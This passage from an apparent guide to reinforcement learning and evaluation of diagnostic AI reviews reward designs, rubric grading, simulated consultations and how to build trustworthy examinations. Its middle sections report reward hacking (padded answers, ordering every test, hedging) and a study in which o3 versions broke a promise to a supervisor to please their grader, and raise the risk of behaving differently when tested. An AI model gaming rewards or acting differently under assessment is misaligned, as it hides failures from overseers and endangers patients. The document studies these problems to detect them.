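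On the test sets with human labels, F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, by up to 13.2%. On the 1,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled, it rose from 0.640 to 0.707 for Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.658 for Phi-3, but fell from 0.809 to 0.804 for Llama. On the main test set, Llama and Qwen had found fewer of the five pneumonia cases after fine-tuning, but they now returned to their earlier counts of three and four. Phi-3's count fell from three to two.

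The format points were enough to bring back written reasoning, even in Llama, which had stopped giving any, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasons were true. Two radiologists compared explanations for 50 reports. One preferred the version after reinforcement learning in 30 cases and the earlier version in 17, and the other preferred the later version in 18 and the earlier one in 11. Fine-tuning on 200 reports with written reasons led to better reasoning than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning generally led to more accurate lists of findings.

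Fang and colleagues tried two rewards on Qwen3-4B after it had learned to imitate successful consultations. One paid only for the right diagnosis. The other also paid for the clinicians' remaining requirements:

reward = (2 × diagnosis + required actions + limits on those actions + share of required questions asked) / 5

They tested both versions on the same 50 held-out cases as before.

| | After imitation | Diagnosis-only reward | Combined reward |
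|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 42% |
| Required questions asked | 77.5% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Cases with all required tests and other actions | 33% | 32% | 32% |
| Full passes | 8% | 10% | 6% |

Fang and colleagues rightly call the gains uncertain. A rate of 44% is 22 cases out of 50, and imitation would have got about 20. The 95% confidence interval for the change in full passes runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 12 with the first reward, and from a loss of 11 to a gain of 7 with the second. The results also come from early in training. After 30 updates of eight cases each, the model had seen at most 240 of the 283 training cases. Still, it is discouraging that rewarding the model for its questions and tests improved neither.

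Even the combined reward misses problems that any clinician would notice. After reinforcement learning, the model met every requirement in one held-out case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. But its transcript includes garbled sentences, and it ended by recording a broad diagnosis with high confidence.

This kind of reward also reproduces the weaknesses of the labels. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and a wrong label rewards the wrong answer in every training pass. This second problem is why correcting the labels of MedCalc-Bench, the collection of risk-score calculations, made such a difference to the model trained on them.

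### A reward model that stands in for clinicians

A reward model is a second model that learns to predict which answers experts would approve. In the classic design, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. It can then score any number of new answers, including open-ended ones that can't be checked against a fixed label. The main expense is collecting enough comparisons from clinicians.

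Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) avoided most of that expense in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. For their method, ClinMPO, five psychiatrists wrote the scoring criteria. GPT-5 then wrote 18,569 question-answer pairs from 4,474 psychiatry articles, and a reward model with 8 billion weights learned to apply the criteria from these pairs rather than from clinicians' preferences between answers. Five criteria for medical content are worth up to 2 points each. Clarity and organisation each add or subtract 1 point, so content accounts for 10 of the 12 possible points.

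Three clinicians later compared the answers Qwen3-8B gave to 521 questions before and after ClinMPO training, without knowing which was which. The table counts only pairs where both the clinicians' majority and the reward model preferred one answer.

| Criterion | Pairs | Same preference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content | 205 | 71.7% |
| Clarity | 152 | 100% |
| Organisation | 72 | 97.2% |

The reward model was therefore least reliable on the criterion that matters most. The clinicians found fewer medical errors after training in 48.9% of the questions and more in 22.3%. A rule that always chose the trained model's answer would have matched them in about 69% of the questions where they saw a difference (48.9 / 71.2), which is close to the reward model's 71.7%. On clarity, the same rule would have been right about 96% of the time. These comparisons are rough because the two analyses count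 preferences slightly differently. The test also provides little evidence of how well the reward model can rank answers in GRPO, where all the answers in a group come from the same model.

Training raised accuracy on 1,737 psychiatric questions from 24.8% to 30.4% for the model with 4 billion weights, and by 4.1 points to 32.4% for the one with 8 billion. Senior medical students averaged 30.9%. The scores are low because Lin and colleagues kept only questions that at most 8 of 13 language models had answered correctly. They also ran GRPO with a plain match to the official answer as the reward. ClinMPO scored 1.3 to 3.0 points higher than this at these two sizes, depending on the model and on how they grouped the questions. That is a modest gain for the work of building a second model, although a plain match does not work for questions without an answer key.

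When training turned a right answer into a wrong one, the clinicians' average score for medical content fell by 1.88, but their average scores for clarity and organisation rose by 0.38 and 0.25. A reviewer who judges partly by how well an explanation reads would find these new mistakes harder to catch than the old model's mistakes.

### Rubrics from physicians and from models

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer that can be checked one at a time, such as "advises going to hospital today". A language model, usually called the judge, marks the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the sum of those marks. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Having physicians write them for a training set is expensive because so many are needed. Zhu and colleagues needed 59,378 criteria for their 5,166 questions.

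They used language models instead. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors and kept only criteria that all three had proposed, up to ten per question. Each list also included two general criteria, factual correctness and appropriateness. Two medical experts then reviewed the criteria for 17 questions without knowing where they came from. Both rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Like a vote among doctors with the same teachers, agreement between models cannot remove a mistake that all three share. It also discards good criteria that only one model proposed.

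The trained model's score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 6.3 to 39.0. Criteria from a single model raised it only to between 23.6 and 26.0. Its scores on other medical tests changed much less.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, hard part (rubrics) | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| DiagnosisArena (choosing a diagnosis) | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 76.4 | 71.8 |

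Training on rubrics greatly improved the model's score on a test graded with rubrics, but only slightly improved its ability to choose the right diagnosis. The model may have learned to write much better answers without gaining much medical knowledge. It may also have learned what usually scores well on rubrics. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

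Nagar and colleagues based their rubrics on what happened to real patients. They cut each hospital record at a random point. A language model with access to the whole record then wrote a question about the next decision, a reference answer and a list of weighted criteria, with negative weights for unsafe advice. The model being trained saw only the record up to the cut. These rubrics come closer to the patient's interest than an opinion about a written case, but they reward what the hospital team did, which was not necessarily best. To make it more likely that the records showed good care, they left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. The training cases therefore lack many of the patients who did badly, for whom good advice matters most.

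Four physicians examined the results, found no invalid questions in 230 cases, and accepted 89% of the criteria as relevant. When they applied the rubrics themselves, they agreed with the judge on 76.7% of the criteria (kappa 0.42). The judge is therefore a noisy substitute for a physician, and GRPO optimises for its ratings, including any that are wrong.

The small model scored 84.9%, against 77.8% for GPT-5, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of its gain. That training raised its score from 75.3% to 78.0%. The other 7 points came from merging the trained model's weights with those of the original model, a way to recover general abilities lost in training.

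### Simulated consultations

Much of a doctor's work is asking questions and choosing tests, which someone has already done when a system is given a complete case description. In a simulated consultation, the system must do this work itself. Another program plays the patient and supplies the findings, and the reward comes mainly at the end.

In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built such consultations from published reports of rare diseases. The system can question the patient, choose among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consult eight specialist departments and search the medical literature. A consultation typically takes 20 to 30 decisions. Training used nearly 37,000 consultations (256 updates with 144 each), far more than anyone could arrange with real patients.

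For cases with images, the reward for a diagnosis is:

reward = correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √coverage)

Coverage is the share of the available image records for which the system has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 plus 0.90 times the square root of coverage, which gives 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1.00 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, regardless of coverage. This reward discourages lucky guesses, and the square root means that the first reports increase it the most.

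On 2,500 test cases, accuracy rose from 24.7% after imitation to 37.1% after reinforcement learning. When a diagnosis counts only if the system has obtained at least half of the test findings, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. This result is much firmer than the one from 50 cases, and it held over three training runs. The formula for the advantage implies that training cannot strengthen a success that never occurs, and the gains came mostly from cases that other models had sometimes solved. Accuracy on those cases rose from 27.9% to 41.7%, compared with a rise from 7.6% to 10.2% on cases that no tested model had solved.

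The system became worse at one safety skill, noticing when the environment sometimes supplied an image of the wrong body part. It caught 73.3% of these images after imitation and 52.6% after reinforcement learning. Diagnostic accuracy alone would not have revealed this decline. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training signal for spotting faulty images was too coarse.

Test results can also come from a model. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a system called DiagAgent chooses examinations one by one until it commits to a diagnosis. A second model, DiagGym, generates a result for each examination that fits the patient's condition so far. DiagAgent can therefore try a sensible test that the original doctors never ordered, whereas TrustMed-RL would report that test as unavailable. But the results are invented, so if DiagGym makes a disease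 look more typical than it is, DiagAgent learns to diagnose that typical form.

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate rewards for clinical decisions and for questioning the patient. A well-chosen question can then be rewarded even if a later step goes wrong, which is not possible when the only reward comes at the end. But someone must define what makes a question good, and the simulated patient must answer as a real one would. If the simulator gave the patient's whole history after one question, the system would learn to stop asking too soon.

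### Raising the score without helping the patient

Reward hacking means that a system raises its score without improving its answers. This can happen without any intent, because GRPO makes padding more likely if padded answers score higher than the other answers in their group.

Rubrics encourage padding because they add up points, so an answer can make up for missing an important item by including many easy ones. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for "call an ambulance" and 1 point for each of ten pieces of general advice. An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 5 / 15 = 0.33, while one that gives all ten pieces of advice but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 10 / 15 = 0.67.

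*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents this effect in Qwen3-4B. Training on summed rubrics raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In one, the advice to call emergency services first appears after more than 2,000 characters. When a parent wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. A language model did all of this scoring, but two different judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs.

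The incentive was visible before training. The experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed.

| Edit | Summed rubric | Grouped rubric with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. Under the summed rubric, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by no more than that. This check requires no training, so any developer can run it in advance and catch a bad rubric early.

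The proposed remedy, shown in the right-hand column, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the HealthBench score rose to 35.0. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so the remedy only reduces the harm. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model helped only when it also stopped the model from learning.

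Readers can disagree about whether extra material is padding. Nagar and colleagues trained a model that wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Two orthopaedic surgeons valued the thoroughness and preferred the model's answers to GPT-5's in 86% of comparisons. Two family doctors, who wanted the answer first and fewer tests, preferred them in only 48%. A reward based on one specialty's judgments can therefore train a system that another specialty finds tiresome.

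A model can pad a consultation by ordering every test. In TrustMed-RL, the average number of turns spent on examinations and tests rose from 10.2 to 17.8 during reinforcement learning, close to the limit of 20. The number of actions that revealed anything new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. This is expected, because the diagnosis reward gives credit for reports and has no penalty for ordering tests. Real tests cost money, take time and sometimes injure people. A reward that ignores these drawbacks should at least come with a separate count of unnecessary tests.

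A model can raise its score by hedging if the reward penalizes extra diagnoses too lightly, as the accuracy reward of Wei and colleagues does. Suppose a report has 2 of the 13 possible findings. A model that lists all 13 finds both, but only 2 / 13 = 15% of its list is right, so it scores (1 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.58. A model that names two findings and gets one right scores only 0.50. With F1 as the reward, the same answers would score 0.27 and 0.50, so listing everything would score lower. The three models do not seem to have learned to hedge. On the 1,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o, the share of named findings that were right stayed within about 3 points of its earlier level for each model. However, they trained for only one pass, and might have learned to hedge in a longer run.

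Zhu and colleagues penalise wrong claims. Their judge gives +1 for a criterion that the answer meets, 0 if the answer leaves it out and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. Under yes-or-no marking, an answer with two correct points and one error scores 2/3, while an answer with one correct point and two omissions scores 1/3. With the penalty, both score 1/3. The average over six medical tests rose from 49.3 to 51.5. The versions trained with yes-or-no marking did worse on the tests even though they had reached higher rewards during training, about 0.79 against 0.75, so a rising reward is poor evidence that a system is improving.

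The penalty can also discourage the model from mentioning dangerous conditions that it considers possible but unlikely. If the model has a probability p of being right about a point, mentioning it scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and omitting it scores zero, so mentioning it raises the expected score only when p is above one half. A system that follows this rule would reasonably not assert a heart attack that it considers 30% likely, but it should still raise the possibility. The rubric must therefore give credit for naming a dangerous condition as a possibility. The penalty is also the same for a harmless slip and a lethal dose, so one trivial correct statement can cancel out a fatal error unless the developer adds weights.

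The systems in these projects could exploit every reward, so the best protection is a second measure that is not used in training. A team can set aside a few hundred cases, periodically have clinicians score the system's answers to them, and stop training when the reward keeps rising but the clinicians' scores fall.

### Models that side with their grader

In the examples so far, a model drifts towards whatever scores well without representing who is scoring it. A more capable model could work out what its grader wants and aim for that directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

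A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its users act alike when the same behavior satisfies both. To tell the two apart, the experimenters trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the opposite. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

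| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests about style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though its strength varied between tests. In a separate experiment, deliberately training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

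None of these tasks was medical, and the result applies only partly to medical AI. The medical models in this section are far smaller than o3, and most had short training on a narrow set of cases. The reward alone is enough to explain their padding and over-testing, and nobody has shown that they represent a grader at all. The finding matters more to a hospital or company that builds on a large general model, which may already have had a lot of reinforcement learning. The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so a released model may behave better. But Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training may teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing what it pursues.

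The danger is that a diagnostic system would ask careful questions and admit uncertainty in cases that look like an examination, but be less careful on the ward. Ordinary test scores could not reveal this. A developer can check for it by giving the system matched cases, half presented as an assessment and half as routine work, and having clinicians mark both sets without knowing which is which. A difference in marks would be a warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence that the system behaves the same way in both settings, since a capable model may recognise the routine cases as a test too.

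## Building the examination

A system's training score can rise while its answers get worse, so the evidence for sign-off has to come from a separate examination. The examiner needs cases the system has never seen, people to mark the answers, and usually some clinicians to take the same test for comparison. A mistake with any of these can make a mediocre system look ready for clinical use.

### Cases the system has not met

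The obvious leak is a test case that was also a training case. Deleting exact copies does not fix this, because two photographs of one mole, or two notes from one hospital stay, leak nearly as much as a copy. The developer should therefore split a collection by patient, not by picture or note. Pairs that a model generated from a shared summary, as Baidu's did, should also stay on one side of the split.

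General language models create a second leak, because their training data include much of the public web. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that publishes its teaching cases online. Those cases may well have been in some of the models' training data. The safest remedy is to write new cases after the model's training data were collected, and the next best is to use recent ones. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an early version of the study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, used 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published since 2017. They hid the 56 newest from the development team and ran nothing on them until the design was final. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training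 data ended, and the AI systems tended to do better on them than on the whole collection, so memorization probably explains little of their success.

A test also becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers adjust the system after seeing the results, they fit it a little more closely to those particular cases. This happens even if nobody changes the model's weights, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge about MAI-DxO, which consists of instructions around an existing model. An outside body can slow this process by keeping the cases private and returning only the total score. If the system runs on a company's servers, the examiner should also make sure the company cannot keep the questions for later training.

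### Outside examiners and blind marking

The experts who wrote the training answers should not write or mark the test. The system has learned their habits, so they would tend to give it credit for agreeing with them. A disease they habitually overlook would also be missing from the training, the test and the marking.

The markers should not know whether a person or a machine wrote an answer. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) kept the case writers, answerers and markers separate. A group of 145 Kenyan nurses wrote thousands of vignettes (short written cases) from their own work. Fifty-one medical graduates answered them by hand, and five language models answered a random sample of 507. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers on 11 qualities from 1 (very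 poor) to 5 (excellent) without being told the source.

| Quality | Clinicians' average | Averages of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Free of demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The gaps are large, but the clinicians and the models had different tasks. The clinicians had to answer as if advising a nurse, whose basic competence they could assume. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. The models' instructions cast them as a professor of primary healthcare and asked them to use local guidelines where appropriate. The median clinician answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A doctor loses marks for not reminding a nurse to take the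 patient's temperature, which a thousand-word answer has probably mentioned.

Length also weakens the blinding, because a marker can guess who wrote a long, neatly organised answer. Mwaniki and colleagues concede this and warn against reading the higher scores as better performance with real patients. Their results suggest that a nurse who asked one of these models would get fuller advice than from a junior doctor, without much more irrelevant material, but they don't show which of the two knows more medicine.

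The markers also disagreed with each other considerably. Mwaniki and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Depending on the quality being rated, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models', where a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa was probably low partly because most of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale, which reduces it. Noisy marking still can't easily explain a gap of 1.5 points between clinicians and models. The differences among the models, mostly under half a point, are too small to rank them confidently.

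An examiner can avoid much of this by giving both sides the same instructions and word limit, and by typing out handwritten answers. The examiner can also ask the markers to guess the source of each answer. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the examiner should report that.

### What each format measures

| Format | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
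| Multiple choice | Recognising the right answer | Producing an answer without a list |
| Open written case | Reaching and explaining a conclusion from given facts | Finding those facts |
| Consultation with an actor | Questioning, explaining and bedside manner | Physical examination, and anything the actor's script does not cover |
| Step-by-step case | Choosing questions and tests, and knowing when to stop | How real patients talk, and the pain and delay that tests cause |

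Multiple-choice exams are cheap, and two markers can hardly disagree about the score. They also make models look better than any other format does. The 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all did worse without the options. Even within a multiple-choice exam, a single total can hide large differences between question types. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 125 questions from China's licensing exam for prenatal ultrasound to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4 and two physicians. The table leaves out one question type, on which the chief physician came fourth of the five.

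| Type of question | Chief physician | Less senior physician | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (21) | 19 | 19 | 19–20 |
| Matching related concepts (16) | 15 | 15 | 15–16 |
| Single cases (20) | 19 | 13 | 12–14 |
| Linked questions on a developing case (47) | 44 | 36 | 42–45 |
| Whole exam (125) | 112 | 100 | 105–107 |

The models scored close to the chief physician on the whole exam, but on the single cases the chief physician led the best model by 25 percentage points and the other two by 35. Guo, Du and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but are not ready to reason on their own.

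That conclusion relies heavily on 20 questions and one doctor. The 25-point lead is only five questions. If the chief physician and Grok-4 were equally good, the probability of a split at least that lopsided would be at least one in 16 by an exact test, which misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. The models also did about as well as the chief on the linked questions, where the examinee has to keep reasoning as new information arrives. The less senior physician did no better than the models on the single cases. A hospital could reasonably respond to the result by running a longer test made up entirely of cases.

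Rao and colleagues took a similar idea further by following each of their 29 cases through its stages: differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Models did best on final diagnosis and worst on differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Rao and colleagues attribute this to models settling on one answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

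The marking may explain much of it. An answer passed only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. If a question lists eight conditions and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, it gets all eight right in only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of attempts and fails the other 83%. The same model would fail only 20% of the time on a question with one decision. In the study's regression, which compares average accuracy, differential diagnosis scored about 21 points below final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but it sounds much less alarming than the failure rates. The result may also understate what the same models could do in normal use, because one medical student marked each answer and the models ran with their optional reasoning settings switched off.

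Rao and colleagues combine the scores for the five stages into one by plotting them on a five-sided chart and measuring the area. This is equivalent to multiplying the scores of neighbouring stages and averaging the products, so a model that gets 90% at every stage scores 0.81 and one that gets 80% scores 0.64. The combined score spreads the models out more than plain accuracy does, but most of the extra spread comes from this squaring. It ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.98. A table showing the score for each stage would be more useful to a hospital.

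AI looked much better at early diagnosis in a study that used real emergency records. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center asked an OpenAI reasoning model for a diagnosis at three moments, from the first assessment in the emergency room to admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. Rao and colleagues used different cases, models and marking, so neither result refutes the other, but reading only one of the studies would make the question seem more settled than it is.

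In a consultation with an actor, the system has to draw out the facts itself. In Google's study of the chatbot AMIE, published in *Nature* in 2025, actors working from 159 scenarios held text chats with AMIE and with 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which they were talking to. Specialists who rated the consultations preferred AMIE on 30 of 32 qualities, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The design copies the practical exams that medical schools use, and it tests listening and explaining in a way no written case can. But the medium favoured AMIE, because chatbots always work by text chat and doctors rarely meet a new patient that way. Actors also know the script and describe the symptoms more clearly than many ill people could.

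### Cases in which tests must be ordered and paid for

Microsoft's examination, SDBench, makes the system under test find the evidence itself and assigns a price to that evidence. *SDBench*, a guide to the published version by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes three roles. The system under test gets a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it asks questions, orders tests or commits to a final diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and answers only what the system asks. A third, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

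In the early version of the study, the system has to name a specific test to get a result; a request for "blood work" is too vague. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and each test costs what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. These prices discourage ordering nearly every test available, as TrustMed-RL learned to do.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to waste and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other things, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis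 for $795.

The peer-reviewed results appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports more than 300 cases, all highly unusual. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases.

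The cost figures from the early version help to separate what the five-doctor arrangement adds from what o3 could already do.

| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from o3. The arrangement mostly lowered the cost, although it also made weaker models considerably more accurate. The physicians' row covers only the 56 newest cases, while the other rows cover all 304, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

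At first, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a system ordered a test that the published case did not mention. This hinted that the real doctors had not looked there, so the answer probably lay elsewhere. The gatekeeper now invents a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, raise the same issue for another step-by-step test. When a model stops asking depends partly on the simulator's replies and the limit on turns, so a good score for "knowing when to stop" can be partly due to the simulator.

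None of the patients in the New England Journal cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so nobody can calculate specificity from these cases. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do very well on them. To fix this, the examiner should add ordinary patients to the test before drawing any conclusion about a general clinic.

### Fair conditions for the clinicians

Physicians scored 20% in the first version of the MAI-DxO study and 36% in the published version. In the first, 21 generalists from the US and Britain worked through the cases in a chat window, spending about 12 minutes on each. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, other online sources or language models because the published cases could be found online. But doctors faced with a baffling patient don't work under such a ban. In the published version, the physicians could consult reference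 materials. Other details may have changed too, so access to these materials may not account for the whole difference. The headline claim fell from "four times as accurate" to "more than twice", while MAI-DxO's own score hardly changed.

Both comparisons still use generalists. A family doctor would refer most of these patients to a specialist, and the right specialist would presumably do better. The comparisons are fair for judging what a rural practice with no specialist nearby could gain, but they are much less relevant to a university hospital, where the system would be used alongside a team of specialists.

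Identical conditions don't automatically make a comparison fair. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, ten physicians worked on hospital cases under the same conditions as an AI system called MIRA. The interface was built for a program, so it suited MIRA better than the doctors, who are used to seeing the patient and don't normally have to type every request. The ten physicians also included a radiologist and a newly licensed doctor, which makes their average hard to interpret.

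The number of clinicians matters as much as their working conditions. In *AgentClinic*, a test with simulated patients, three physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. The strongest of the 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62%, and GPT-4 scored 52%. With a margin that wide, the physicians could have been far better or far worse than either model.

A developer who wants a hospital to believe its comparison of the AI with clinicians should recruit clinicians from the specialty that now does the work. These clinicians should get a practice session, their usual references and a realistic amount of time. If they can then look up the answers, the cases are too public, and replacing the cases is better than taking away the references.

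### Letting a model do the marking

Many examinations use a language model as the marker, and how far to trust it depends mostly on what it has to judge. SDBench's judge only has to determine whether two descriptions mean the same disease, closely enough that treatment would stay the same. Microsoft's own physicians independently marked 112 of the same diagnoses, 56 from MAI-DxO and 56 from people. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the human ones. The judge was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO ran on, which could have biased it towards familiar wording, but the physicians' marks suggest that any such bias was small.

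Judging whether advice is good is harder. Physicians and the model judge agreed much less closely on Nagar and colleagues' criteria for treatment plans. Physicians do not agree very well with each other on such questions, as the Kenyan ratings show, so some of this disagreement would remain whoever did the marking.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known test of this second kind. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, which 262 physicians wrote to cover accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. OpenAI found that its model grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The strongest model at the time, o3, scored 60%. Rao and colleagues object that tests like HealthBench use language models to create their cases and scoring rules, which makes it unclear what they measure. The objection is fair for the conversations,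 many of which are synthetic, but weaker for the criteria, since physicians wrote them.

The greater problem for sign-off is that a good HealthBench score shows that an answer contains what physicians wanted to see, but not that a biopsy or the later course of illness confirmed it. Training on similar rubrics can also inflate the score, as it did for Qwen3-4B. HealthBench is useful for ruling out weak models early, but a hospital should not accept it as the main evidence that a system can diagnose.

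If a model marks the answers, physicians should re-mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks. The sample should include some wrong answers that are fluent and well organised, because these are the errors a model is most likely to pass and a patient is most likely to believe.

### Signs that a test score should not be trusted

- The cases were on the web before the model's training data ended, and there is no separate result for newer ones.
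- The developers saw the test results, changed the system and then reported a score on the same cases.
- The same experts wrote the training answers and marked the test.
- The report counts thousands of answers but few patients. Rao and colleagues collected 16,254 responses, all about the same 29 cases.
- The system's answers are several times longer than the clinicians', and nobody checked whether the markers could tell them apart.
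- The clinicians had no access to their usual references, came from the wrong specialty or numbered only two or three.
- Everyone in the test is ill, so false alarms cannot show up.
- There is one overall figure and no breakdown by type of question or by disease.
- A small change in the rules, such as partial credit or a second guess, would reverse the conclusion.
- A language model did the marking, and the only people who checked it work for the developer.
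- The report leaves out cases that the system refused, failed to finish or answered in the wrong format.

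## Setting the pass mark

A pass mark is a standard, set in advance, for deciding whether an examination score is good enough. Developers and regulators use four kinds, often in combination.

| Kind of mark | Example | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity above 85%, specificity above 82.5% | A yes-or-no decision with a trustworthy reference standard | The right numbers depend on how common the disease is |
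| No worse than clinicians by more than a margin | Sensitivity at most 5 points below theirs | A system that takes over work whose current quality is known | A low standard if the clinicians do badly |
| Agreement rate | Physicians accept more than 98% of decisions | Routine decisions with no biopsy or panel to settle them | Physician and system can be wrong together |
| Limit on dangerous errors | No missed emergency in 3,000 cases | Any system that could seriously hurt someone, next to another mark | It takes a great many cases |

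### Fixing the mark before the test

A team that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can let almost anything pass. If sensitivity comes out at 84%, the team can set the mark at 80%. It can also keep the mark and change the scoring, for instance by dropping blurred photographs or counting borderline cases as healthy. Suppose a system that should fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck under each way of scoring the test. With ten independent ways to choose from, the chance that it passes under at least one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Real scoring choices overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but a hospital that sees only the passing version can't correct for the others.

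The developer should write down the measure, the reference standard, the score needed to pass, the number of cases, how to count cases without a usable result, and whether a system that fails may be tested again. It should send a copy to someone outside the company before testing the first case.

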